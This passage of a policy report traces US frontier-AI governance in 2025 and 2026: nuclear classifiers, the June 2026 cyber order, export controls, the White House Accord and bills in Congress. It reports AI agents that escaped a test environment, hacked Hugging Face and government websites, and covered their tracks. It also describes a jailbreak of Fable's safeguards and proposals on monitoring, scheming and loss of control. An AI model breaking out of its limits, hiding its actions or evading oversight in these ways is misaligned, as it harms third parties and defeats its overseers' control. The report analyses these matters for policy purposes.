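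NNSA and Anthropic found a partial way around this problem that let the agency share its judgment about which conversations were worrying without handing over weapon designs. NNSA spent a year attacking Anthropic's Claude models to look for nuclear risks, then drew up a list of warning signs in conversations, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a separate AI system that sorts nuclear-related conversations into harmless and concerning ones. It should pass a student's question about how a reactor works but flag someone trying to learn how to build a bomb.

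Anthropic also protected its own sensitive information by testing the classifier on more than 300 artificial prompts rather than users' real conversations, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. NNSA checked whether the classifier had judged the prompts correctly. Anthropic announced the result in August 2025 in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* and promised to share the method with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum.

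The classifier was 96% accurate in preliminary testing, according to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*. If that figure comes from the 300 or so artificial prompts, the classifier made about a dozen mistakes. Such a small test can't show how it would perform on real traffic, where almost every conversation about nuclear subjects is harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations would raise 10,000 false alarms in every million of them. Anthropic had already used the classifier on a limited share of Claude's traffic and said early results were good, but it was judging its own product.

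NNSA's project with AI developers began under Biden and continued under Trump. The agency's formal role became less clear in June 2026, when Trump replaced the memorandum that had made it responsible for testing AI models for nuclear and radiological risks. His order on frontier models that month set a threshold only for cyber capabilities. NNSA can still get access to the models through the classified tests that the center's May 2026 agreements allow.

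That route depends on companies' cooperation, and by April 2026 the administration was on bad terms with Anthropic, NNSA's partner on the classifier. But most testing of AI models for nuclear risk is secret, so the public record is a poor guide to how much takes place.

### The end of the Homeland Security weapons office

Homeland Security's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office had a mission that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Congress created it in 2018 by merging two other offices. The founding law gave its head the powers of an older nuclear detection office, as well as chemical and biological responsibilities. The office used intelligence and detection technology, and helped state and local authorities prepare for attacks.

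The Department of Homeland Security's WMD office was in trouble before Trump returned. Its legal authorization was due to expire on 21 December 2023, and Biden's officials campaigned to save the office, according to Government Executive's *Biden administration pleads for WMD office's salvation* (2023). Talking Points Memo's *DOGE Poised to Nix WMD Office at DHS* blames Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, for holding up the renewal. The office still had just over 250 federal employees, and about twice as many contractors, when DOGE came close to shutting it down.

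By May 2026 the office no longer existed, according to *DHS CWMD Office to Close* (2026), a post on the specialist blog Chemical Facility Security News. The blog attributed the closure to the department's 2026 spending law, under which Homeland Security spread the office's work, money and staff among its other parts. A former training manager said her group had moved to the Federal Emergency Management Agency. A career official would now coordinate the work instead of an assistant secretary, which probably means less influence in the department. The blog is weak evidence for the details, but its account is consistent with the office's long struggle to survive.

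The office's breakup affected AI policy, although AI wasn't the cause. Biden had relied on Homeland Security for part of the work on AI and CBRN weapons. The department can still do such work, but no single office is now responsible for the whole subject. The case also weakens the idea that bipartisan concern about security was enough to protect a program. Congress let the office's authorization lapse and then broke up the office, even though few missions seem safer from cuts than stopping a nuclear or biological attack.

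### The four parts of CBRN compared

The Action Plan also covers chemical and radiological risks, but the public record contains much less about them than about biological and nuclear risks. DNA screening helps a little with chemical risk, because a few toxins such as ricin count as both chemical and biological weapons. But it can't stop someone from buying the ingredients of nerve gas. NNSA is responsible for radiological risk, including "dirty bombs", which scatter radioactive material with ordinary explosives, but its published work with Anthropic dealt with conversations about nuclear topics.

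The government kept CBRN as a single category in its plans but treated the parts very differently in practice. Biology gained binding rules, and an expert agency with a public project remained responsible for testing AI models for nuclear risks. For chemical and radiological weapons, the public record consists mostly of assigned responsibilities, so it is unclear how much testing of AI models has been done.

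| Risk | Responsible agencies in late 2026 | Current policy | Public evidence of activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | The center for unclassified tests; Homeland Security, without a dedicated weapons office | Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan; testing voluntary | No separate test in the center's five reports on Chinese models |
| Biological | The center for testing models; OSTP, NIST and the health and agriculture departments for research and DNA screening | Research policy of July 2026 and screening policy of November 2026, both tied to federal funding; testing of models voluntary | Two new policies and a short section in the center's report on GLM-5.2 |
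| Radiological | NNSA for expertise; Homeland Security, without a dedicated weapons office | The Action Plan; testing voluntary | No separate test in the center's five reports |
| Nuclear | NNSA, with the center as the developers' main contact | The Action Plan and the center's agreements with developers; testing voluntary | A year of testing Claude and the classifier of August 2025 |

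## Claude Mythos, the June 2026 order and the September accord

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 named cyberattacks and CBRN weapons as dangers the most powerful models might soon pose. Less than a year later, Trump signed an order on frontier models that covered hacking but not weapons. The main reason was Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic introduced in spring 2026.

Mythos could find flaws in software and write code to exploit them better than any earlier model. Anthropic feared that hackers would use such a model to attack critical infrastructure, so it did not release Mythos to the public. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave access to a small group of American technology companies and financial institutions, including makers of software that much of the internet depends on. It also shared the model with the government.

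Officials had no procedure for a model like Claude Mythos, so they improvised one. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) relays press reports that the White House stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access, and describes the result as an ad hoc licensing process for a single model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable, according to tests by OpenAI and UK AISI, but the government scrutinized access to it less closely.

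It was also unclear who was in charge. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led much of the response. The Commerce Department wanted to keep leading model testing, but the intelligence agencies wanted to take over. In mid-May Kevin Hassett, the head of the National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system like the one the Food and Drug Administration uses for new medicines. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, rebuked him on social media, saying that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". Hassett's proposal shows how much the model had unsettled the administration of a president who had campaigned against AI regulation.

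### The signing that Trump called off

By then, officials from several departments had spent weeks negotiating an executive order. Under the draft, developers could volunteer their most advanced models for testing by security agencies before release. Kahn puts the testing period at up to 90 days, while SiliconANGLE (2026) reports at least 90 days. A minimum would restrict release schedules more, since a maximum would let companies negotiate a shorter period. Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated support for the plan.

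Others in the industry asked the White House to cut the period to 14 days, according to *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026). One of the article's sources said the industry also wanted the intelligence agencies to lead the reviews. If that is right, the companies helped to move testing toward the NSA. A summary that companies saw on 19 May already gave the NSA the final say over which models the order would cover.

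Trump planned to sign the order on Thursday 21 May, with technology executives around him. Some were on their way to Washington when he called off the signing. David Sacks, who had stepped down as his AI and crypto adviser in late March, had attended briefings on the order that week, and White House officials believed he would support it. But on Wednesday night Sacks began to raise concerns. On Thursday morning he called Trump without telling even his own staff, according to a senior White House official. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies both develop advanced AI models, also spoke to Trump in those hours.

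Sacks reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating and that government reviews would slow them down and hurt the United States in its race with China. He feared that a voluntary process would work like a license and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. Trump gave reporters much the same reason, saying that he "didn't like certain aspects of it," that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way.

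The Action Plan had used competition with China to justify testing American models, but Sacks and Trump now cited it as a reason to delay a testing program.

Accounts of the decision differ in emphasis, and nearly all rely on unnamed sources. One source in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) said that Trump "just hates regulation" and dismissed the order as something only "doomers" wanted. Four people told Cai and colleagues that the guest list also played a part, because several chief executives could not come at short notice. Another source told Axios that the industry was unsure why the Treasury should lead on software flaws, or whether a company sharing a model with Washington could still give it to an allied government for testing.

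More than 60 of Trump's own supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had signed a letter that week urging him to test and approve powerful models before release. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, 79% of Republican voters favored testing before release and 87% wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security. The group had an interest in the result, but the letter suggests that Republican support for such controls was real.

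### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

Trump signed a revised version 12 days later, on 2 June. It cut the maximum period for government access from the draft's 90 days to 30, still above the industry's 14. It is not clear who chose 30 days. The NSA and the Treasury kept leading roles, although the Treasury's role had puzzled people in the industry.

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), has five sections. In the first, Trump praised his removal of "bureaucratic constraints" on AI developers but accepted that advanced AI raised "new national security considerations". He made it US policy to strengthen government and private computer systems against outside threats and to protect American inventions from theft by adversaries.

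Section 2, the longest list of tasks, is about defending computers:

- The Defense Department and the committee for national security systems had 30 days to give priority to the cyber defense of their networks.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, had 30 days to issue directives that civilian agencies must follow. It also had to help rural hospitals, community banks, local utilities and others to get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate.
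- The Treasury had 30 days to form a clearinghouse with other agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators. Its members would coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and get patches to users.
- The budget office had to look for grant money for AI that detects software flaws, and the federal personnel office had to expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists.

Section 3 of the order, which covers frontier models, gave agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. Read strictly, this lets the NSA set the threshold. The summary that companies saw in May went further and gave the NSA the final say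 on individual models, and later commentators read the order that way too.

The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. The threshold is secret, but a developer can ask whether a model it is still building would qualify. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the two sides can choose together. The 30 days run before this first limited release, although JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* describes them as running before public release. A company could show a model to the government, then to selected banks and software makers, and only later to the public. Anthropic had already done something similar with Mythos, but the framework gives the government a formal role in choosing who gets early access.

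The last clause of section 3 prevents the section from being read to authorize "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for new models. The clause directly addresses Sacks's fear about licenses, although an earlier draft may have included it too. But it limits only section 3, so agencies keep the powers they already have under other laws. Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic.

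In section 4, Trump told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. Existing laws on identity fraud, hacking and wire fraud would apply. Section 5 is mostly standard legal language. It gives nobody a right to sue over the order and makes the work depend on money that Congress has already provided.

Only one of the three dangers in Biden's 2023 definition of a dual-use foundation model, cyberattacks, counts toward the order's threshold. The words "biological", "chemical" and "nuclear" don't appear in the order. A model that could guide a novice through making a virus, but was poor at hacking, would fall outside it. The most advanced general-purpose models are usually good at both, so the cyber threshold may also cover many of the models that matter for biology, but the NSA would be examining them for hacking ability.

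The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points to gaps even on cyber risks. Developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find a problem. The government would also gather sensitive information about models and software flaws in one place, which attackers might target. Funding for much of the work is uncertain, and the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget. Democratic congressman Don Beyer objected that companies could still release powerful models "without undergoing meaningful evaluation or review", and that the order gave no clear guidance on what would happen after agencies identified a threat.

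CISA, the main civilian agency for dealing with cyber risks, was shrinking even though cyber was now the government's leading AI risk. It had lost more than 1,000 employees since Trump returned to office, according to Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026), and in the spring the administration had proposed cutting its programs by $700 million.

### Who checks the NSA's standard

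Mingyan Liu made a different criticism in October in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). On her reading, the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, and no outside body with technical expertise can catch a mistake. The order also has no public criteria for a trusted partner, so a company that the government turns down can't tell whether the decision was fair.

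Liu proposed that research centers that work for the Defense Department, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and parts of MITRE, assess the evaluation standards. These centers already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they take no money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organization does.

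Her first proposal would protect the process from the companies better than from the government. The new assessors would be checking the work of the NSA, which is part of their main customer, the Defense Department. That would still be better than no check. Publishing the criteria for partners would reveal nothing about how to attack a system. Officials could defend the order by pointing to the duty to consult the national cyber director, the science adviser and CISA. All three can question the NSA's judgment, but the first two work in the White House and CISA has its own duties under the order.

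### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released two new models on 9 June, a week after the order. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work. Fable 5, the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards, went on general sale. Three days later, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026). The ban covered foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

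The Commerce Department relied on export-control law, under which showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export". The department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the directive, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Lutnick signed the letter that ended it. It is less clear whether the idea for the directive came from his department or the White House.

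The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, many weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same code, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic concluded that the method had not unlocked any ability specific to Mythos.

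This is the company's account, but outsiders can easily repeat the comparison with other models, so Anthropic had good reason to get it right. If the account is correct, the restriction did little to keep the knowledge from attackers. The nationality rule also fit the danger poorly. It cut off a British engineer at Anthropic from her employer's model, but it would have allowed an American criminal who knew the Amazon method to keep using Fable if the company had been able to tell its users apart by nationality.

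Some observers thought the administration was punishing Anthropic. In February, during the dispute over military use, Trump had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and in March the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk", a designation it was challenging in court. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked in the Trump administration, said he couldn't tell whether the directive was legal warfare against one company or "extreme national-security hawkery". He found it absurd that officials who wanted to sell advanced chips to China would keep the best American models from Britain. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, blamed Anthropic for describing its product as dangerous so often that the government believed it.

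The way the controls ended fits the security explanation a little better. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon method in more than 99% of cases but also refused harmless programming requests more often. According to the company, researchers from the center tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. The government let a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted all the controls on 30 June, 18 days after they began. OpenAI was on better terms with the administration, but it also limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal".

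Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He could restore the controls if Anthropic failed to do so. Anthropic also promised officials early access to major new models and their safeguards, staff to work beside the government's testers, and computing power for the tests. In some ways these promises go beyond Biden's reporting duty, which covered tests that companies had run themselves. Anthropic calls the arrangement voluntary, but it made its promises to a department that had just shut down its two newest products.

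The company had said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with clear and fair procedures. It now joined Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others in drafting a common scale for jailbreaks. The scale would measure how much ability a jailbreak adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Such a scale might have settled the argument over the Amazon report in days. Without one, officials had no agreed way to tell a minor fault from a serious one, and they treated the fault in the report as serious.

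### The framework of August 2026

The agencies had until 1 August to finish the benchmark and the voluntary framework. On 3 August the White House said the framework was ready, and an official told reporters that the work had met its deadline and that talks on the next steps had begun. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes cybersecurity assessments that developers can choose to join. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House did not release the document, the measures testers would use or when companies would start.

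The center had good reason to keep some of its benchmark questions secret, but it is harder to see why the rules of participation had to be secret too. The public could not tell which companies had joined, whether the agencies had stayed within the 30 days or what they would do if a model performed alarmingly well. By then the center had also stopped publishing its reviews of American models, which removed the other obvious way for outsiders to follow the government's work.

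### Agents that acted on their own

Mythos had raised the fear that people would use a model to attack computers. Over the summer, AI agents attacked real computers without anyone telling them to. In July, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment during a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face. Nearly 700 agents took part and tried to cover their tracks, according to a Reuters report cited in IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*. Anthropic disclosed that its agents had also broken into other organizations' systems. More cases followed, and companies often reported them weeks or months late.

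The June order fit these incidents poorly. Its section on crime concerns people who use AI agents to break in, but these agents were pursuing a test objective and chose the attack themselves. In early August, critics blamed the government's limited response on Trump's ties to the technology industry, according to ARY News' *Trump's tech ties come under fire after AI agents go rogue* (2026). In mid-September, Trump told a technology conference that fears of AI taking over were "all a hoax", though he also said that "we have to be careful".

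On 25 September the New York Times reported that OpenAI agents had tampered with the websites of the Education Department, the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission during the summer. OpenAI found out only much later, according to Raw Story's *Scorn as rogue AI bots hit Trump agencies* (2026).

### The White House Accord

Four days later, on 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

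The accord is a single page. Each company promises four layers of control: monitoring of its models, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent board members to oversee them all. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the first layer, which commits the companies to monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of their models in areas like "cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats" and to make sure that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

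The last promise is about loss of control, which Lutnick had left off the center's list of risks in June 2025. Like "loss of control", "alignment" is a term from AI safety research, and it refers to whether a model does what its developers intend. As recently as July 2026, the Congressional Research Service had described federal policy as moving away from that subject and toward protecting AI from outside attack. The summer's incidents are the most likely reason the subject returned, since they came shortly before the accord and the new promise describes almost exactly what the agents had done.

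But it returned in a narrow form. A model that deceived its developers or copied itself to another server might break the promise if it entered someone else's system to do so, but if it stayed within its own company's computers, only the vaguer word "alignment" would apply. The table compares the accord with the two executive orders.

| Danger | Biden's definition of a dual-use foundation model, 2023 | Threshold in Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Controls in the accord, September 2026 |
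|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Named | The only test | Named |
| Biological and chemical misuse | Named | Absent | Named |
| Nuclear and radiological misuse | Named | Absent | Not named |
| Loss of control | Named, as evading human control | Absent | Named, as hacking or unintended access |
| Present harms | Not named | Absent | Not named |
| Effect on developers | Binding duty to report | Voluntary access for the government | Voluntary promises |

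Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it leaves each company to find its own auditor and has no common method of testing. The companies did agree to meet regularly and set standards, but those meetings carry a legal risk. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), plaintiffs had already sued AI companies under antitrust law for allegedly coordinating the pace of development.

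The same law firm compares the accord to the voluntary promises that Biden obtained from AI companies in 2023. Trump's version is stronger on outside audits and the duties of company boards, and it came when models were far more powerful. But like Biden, he was relying on companies to keep their word. The signatories accepted only that it "may make sense" over time to turn their promises into law. Crowell & Moring saw the accord as a step back from June, when Trump had set up a process for the government to examine models itself. That seems right for cyber, since the accord gives agencies no new access to models. For biology, chemistry and loss of control, the accord added something despite being unenforceable, because the June order had offered nothing in those areas.

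### The Super Intelligence Force

At the signing, Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, who had publicly attacked Anthropic; and Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vance and Bessent as members.

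The force has a broader task than the NSA's benchmark. It must coordinate federal policy so that America keeps its lead, plan responses to "SI-enabled threats" (quoted in Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn't leave workers behind*), and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Trump told it to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Consumers and public interest groups might well raise present harms, and Ferguson's agency protects consumers, so those harms could return to the agenda through the report. But Trump put an intelligence chief in charge and made a defense official vice chair.

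The Justice Department then set up its own task force to work with Clayton's, which it announced on 5 November based on an October memorandum. The new task force's job is to protect American AI against misuse by foreign states, international criminal groups, and people or companies that commit fraud or other crimes, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Attorney General Todd Blanche promised to keep the technology from being "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad", in a statement quoted in Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Prosecutors naturally look for a guilty person, but no person had ordered the July attack on Hugging Face.

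Clayton's force took up that problem at a meeting in November. Its members discussed how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks involving AI, and how infrastructure operators could disclose them without fear of being sued. Michael described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents, but the administration did not announce any mandatory reporting requirement. The 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats was due to lapse in early December.

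Outages hit airlines, Microsoft Outlook and JPMorgan Chase the same month, after security workers had spent October dealing with a wave of newly discovered software flaws. Many people suspected that AI was the common cause, but Microsoft and JPMorgan both denied that a cyberattack was to blame, and Microsoft also ruled out AI. Only an outage at the NSA had a publicly confirmed link to AI. Clayton said that the agency's internal communications system went down while staff were patching a flaw that researchers had found with heavy help from AI. His force's report is due around the beginning of February 2027 and had not appeared by late November.

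## Bills in Congress and who backed them

The NSA's review of new models, the center's testing agreements and the White House Accord all depend on companies' consent, and a president could end any of them. Congress could make testing compulsory, or at least give the center a basis in law. Since 2024, members of both parties have introduced bills to do one or the other. In 2025, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation claimed that the center's survival reflected support from both parties, and the bills are one way to check that claim.

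A bill's introduction is weak evidence of wide support, because any member can introduce one, and a single co-sponsor from the other party is enough for its sponsors to call it bipartisan in a press release. A bill needs wider agreement to pass a committee, and wider still to pass the full House or Senate. Bills that have not become law lapse at the end of each two-year Congress, and the current one ends in early January 2027.

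### The Romney group's four threats

In April 2024, nine months before Trump revoked Biden's AI order, four senators proposed that the government license the most advanced AI models. They were Republicans Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, Democrat Jack Reed of Rhode Island, and Angus King of Maine, an independent who sat with the Democrats. Their proposal addressed only "extreme" risks, meaning biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats.

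The *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), archived in AGORA, took its threshold of 10²⁶ operations from Biden's order. Companies that sold or rented large amounts of computing power would have to report it. Developers would have to notify the government before training a model and get a license before releasing it. The license evaluation "would only consider" safeguards against the four threats. A low-risk model might be licensed for open release, while a riskier one might be licensed only for vetted customers.

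The senators gave their reasons in Senator Jack Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. Romney wanted to keep "foreign adversaries and bad actors" from using AI to cause widespread harm. Moran wanted to reduce the danger without American companies losing their lead over adversaries, and King wanted to protect the public from the four threats. Reed also mentioned "ethical issues" but proposed nothing to address them. The group accepted that AI posed other risks but argued that Congress should put national security first.

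The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI systems that humans can't control, praised the effort but thought the senators' list of risks was too short. MIRI's *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) argues that a powerful autonomous system could cause a catastrophe even if the people using it mean well. The senators had covered misuse but left out loss of control, which Biden had included among the dangers in his definition.

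On 19 December 2024, six weeks after Trump won the presidential election, the group turned its proposal into a bill, with Democrat Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire as a fifth sponsor. They called it the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, a month before Trump made dominance the aim of his own AI order. Some of their language had changed since the spring. In April Romney had spoken of risks to national security "and our humanity at large". In Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, he mentioned only national security. Reed no longer referred to ethics and warned instead that adversaries might use AI against "American security and leadership". The election may not fully explain these changes, because the senators had also spent those months taking comments from the technology industry.

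Under the bill's text, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), a new office in the Commerce Department would oversee frontier models in four steps:

1. The office would write a test for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. The test would measure how far a model increased the danger beyond what a person could do without it.
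2. Developers would run the test themselves before release and send in the results.
3. The office could then review the model's safeguards within 90 days.
4. If the safeguards were too weak, it could forbid the release. The developer could ask for a second review or appeal to the Commerce Secretary.

In her press release, Hassan promised a "presumption of approval", which made the scheme less strict than the April licenses. Another clause barred the office from making developers use the test for any other risk, such as discrimination or loss of control, though officials could study new dangers and report on them to Congress.

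The bill lapsed two weeks later, when that Congress ended and Romney retired. Its sponsors, two Republicans, two Democrats and an independent, had settled on almost the same narrow list of risks before Trump's officials adopted theirs in 2025. But the sponsors wanted the government to have much more power over companies to address those risks than Trump's officials later accepted.

The AI Safety Institute had separate support in the Senate. In July 2024 the Commerce Committee passed the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have authorized the institute in law. Three Democrats, three Republicans and an independent led the bill, according to a press release distributed by Public (2024). The Republicans were Todd Young, Marsha Blackburn and Roger Wicker. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a 2026 version that would do the same for the renamed center. The 2024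 bill is the best support for Carson's claim, because these Republicans backed the office while it still had "safety" in its name and a Democrat was president.

### Longer lists of risks in 2025

In June 2025 two Republicans and two Democrats in the House introduced the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act. The bill would have the NSA write a "playbook" for protecting American AI from foreign adversaries, according to Representative Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation* (2025). The sponsors included the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, John Moolenaar, and its top Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi.

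The sponsors' main concern was theft, and the bill treats advanced AI abilities as American assets that a rival might steal. The copy on congress.wiki covers systems that match or exceed human experts in CBRN matters, hacking, autonomy, persuasion, research or self-improvement. Several of these abilities would also worry someone who feared losing control of AI, and Lutnick had left one of them, autonomy, off the center's list nine days earlier.

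Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, took a very different approach that September. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would set up a testing program in the Energy Department. The program would estimate how likely an advanced system was to cause an "adverse AI incident", which could involve:

- loss of control, which the senators defined broadly enough to include a system that departs from its operators' rules;
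- "scheming", in which a system deceives its developers or operators, for example by hiding what it can do;
- weaponization by a foreign adversary, a terrorist organization or another enemy of the US government;
- a threat to critical infrastructure;
- a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets.

Hawley and Blumenthal added loss of control and some present harms to the Romney group's list. They did not mention discrimination, though some cases of it might count as an erosion of civil liberties. The bill doesn't use the words "chemical", "biological" or "nuclear". It covers such weapons only as part of weaponization, and an American criminal who used a chatbot to make a toxin might not count as an enemy of the government.

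Participation would be compulsory, and developers could not release a model without it. They would also have to hand over the model's code, training data and weights on request. The minimum fine would be $1 million a day. But a developer that cooperated could release its model even after a bad result, because the bill sets no standard that a model must meet. The Romney group's proposal would have let the government forbid a release, though only for five kinds of risk.

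The Energy Secretary would also report to Congress on whether tested systems might approach "superintelligence". The senators defined this as AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks and might modify itself to escape human control. The program would have to propose ways to prevent or manage such a system, including "potential nationalization". This was far from the administration's 2025 position, yet one of the two sponsors was a conservative Republican. In June 2026 the bill was still in committee, according to PolicySoup's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

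### A unanimous vote for the center

The bill that advanced furthest in 2026, the AI Security and Innovation Act, required the least of companies. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 18 June to establish the center in law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) lists his first co-sponsors as Democrat Valerie Foushee and three Republicans, including Brian Babin, the chairman of the House Science Committee. The American Institute of Physics' *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) later listed five Republican and two Democratic co-sponsors.

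The House Science Committee approved the bill 29 to 0 a week after it was introduced. Under a draft from the House Science Committee (2026), the center would make voluntary agreements with developers to evaluate cyber and CBRN risks, much the same duties that Lutnick and the Action Plan had given it. Republicans and Democrats on the committee thus supported the center in the same month that the administration told it to stop publishing its reviews.

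The House Science Committee advanced the bill for a federal AI security center but didn't settle how much to spend on the center. The bill would allow $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice what Congress provided in 2026. Obernolte called this "insufficient" and proposed $100 million but withdrew his amendment, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Babin supported a higher figure but did not want the amount to endanger the bill. If the bill passed, Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending law.

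Roll Call reported that the committee also approved most of the day's other AI bills unanimously, which makes the 29–0 vote less impressive. One of those unanimous votes was for a bill to support standards for determining the origin of digital content, a subject that NIST had dropped from its research agreement in 2025. The two parties could therefore agree on AI topics other than security, at least when a bill created no duties for companies.

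Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, had planned to offer the committee an amendment on how data centers affect nearby communities. She said Republicans threatened to withdraw the whole data center bill if she did, so she held back, which avoided a contentious question and made a unanimous vote easier to get.

### The FRONTIER Act

On 4 June, two days after Trump signed his order on frontier models, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a more ambitious proposal, a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Two more members from each party joined them, and the draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, as Mollenkamp reported for CQ Roll Call. Democrats attacked the override of state laws, while Republicans complained that regulation could undermine innovation, according to Cybersecurity Dive. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion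 Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* notes that many observers thought the draft was unlikely to pass.

The same three Republicans and three Democrats introduced a narrower bill on 23 July, the FRONTIER Act. Its central term is "catastrophic risk". In the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), this means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model must also do one of three things:

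- help someone to develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, with assistance that is not publicly available;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The sponsors included loss of control alongside weapons and hacking, as Biden had in 2023. The definition would exclude bias in hiring, however many people it affected, because such bias causes neither physical injury nor property damage.

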